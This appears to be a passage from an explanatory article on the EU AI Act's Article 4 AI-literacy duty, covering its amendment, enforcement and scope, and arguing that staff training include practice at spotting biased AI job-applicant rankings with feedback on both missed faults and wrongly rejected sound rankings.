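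AI Campus, a German learning platform with an interest in training, welcomed the result in *EU AI Act* (2026) because Article 4 remains mandatory. National authorities began enforcing the article on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026) by MuchSkills, a software company.

The amendment also requires the European Commission and the member states to help organisations, especially small ones, meet the duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The European AI Board, which represents the member states, must recommend common objectives. These could matter more than the change in wording, since "a sufficient level" was never precise.

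The law defines AI literacy more broadly than many researchers do. Its definition includes the skills to make informed use of AI, awareness of its "opportunities and risks", and awareness of the harm it can cause. The definition covers people affected by AI as well as those who operate it, and the introduction to the 2024 law named democratic control as an aim. But Article 4 covers only staff and others working for the organisation. A bank that uses AI to assess loans has to train its loan officers but not the customers whose applications the AI rejects, although those customers may have more need to know how it can go wrong.

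For the general public, the EU relies on policy instead. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes plans to raise awareness and encourage dialogue about AI among citizens. These plans may be useful, but they place no duty on companies.

### What the teaching would need to include

A course on how language models work and how to write good prompts may not be enough for an organisation to meet Article 4. In the survey of American students, those in AI-related fields were no more concerned about concrete products than the others. If technical skill makes people comfortable with AI without helping them notice its faults, such a course could make staff more willing to rely on AI but no better at catching its errors.

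Written information probably isn't enough either. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which gave guidance on the original wording, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. It also suggested extra measures for staff who work with high-risk systems.

Staff need practice at spotting the kind of fault they will meet, and feedback on how well they did. Imagine that Sofia works for a company that uses AI to rank job applicants. Her trainer gives her 50 applications with the AI's rankings. In ten, the AI has marked the applicant down for taking parental leave. Before she starts, Sofia predicts she will catch nine out of ten faulty rankings. She objects to nine rankings, of which six are faulty and three are sound. She has missed four of the ten faults, so she now knows she was overconfident, and the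 trainer can show her the ones she missed.

The sound rankings matter as much as the faulty ones. A frightening lecture might have led Sofia to reject all ten faulty rankings but also 20 sound ones, which would make the system of little use to her company. Counting both the faulty rankings she accepts and the sound ones she rejects shows whether training has improved her judgment or only made her more suspicious. The amended Article 4 doesn't require such an exercise, but the Commission could include one in its practical examples.

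A course should also teach staff about harms they won't discover through experience, such as the supplier misusing applicants' personal data. It should tell them whom to contact and what protection they have if they report a problem.

Some faults show up only when someone compares many cases. If the AI ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, each ranking might look reasonable to Sofia, however well she understands AI. Training can teach her to ask for a comparison of hundreds of rankings, but her employer or a regulator has to carry it out.
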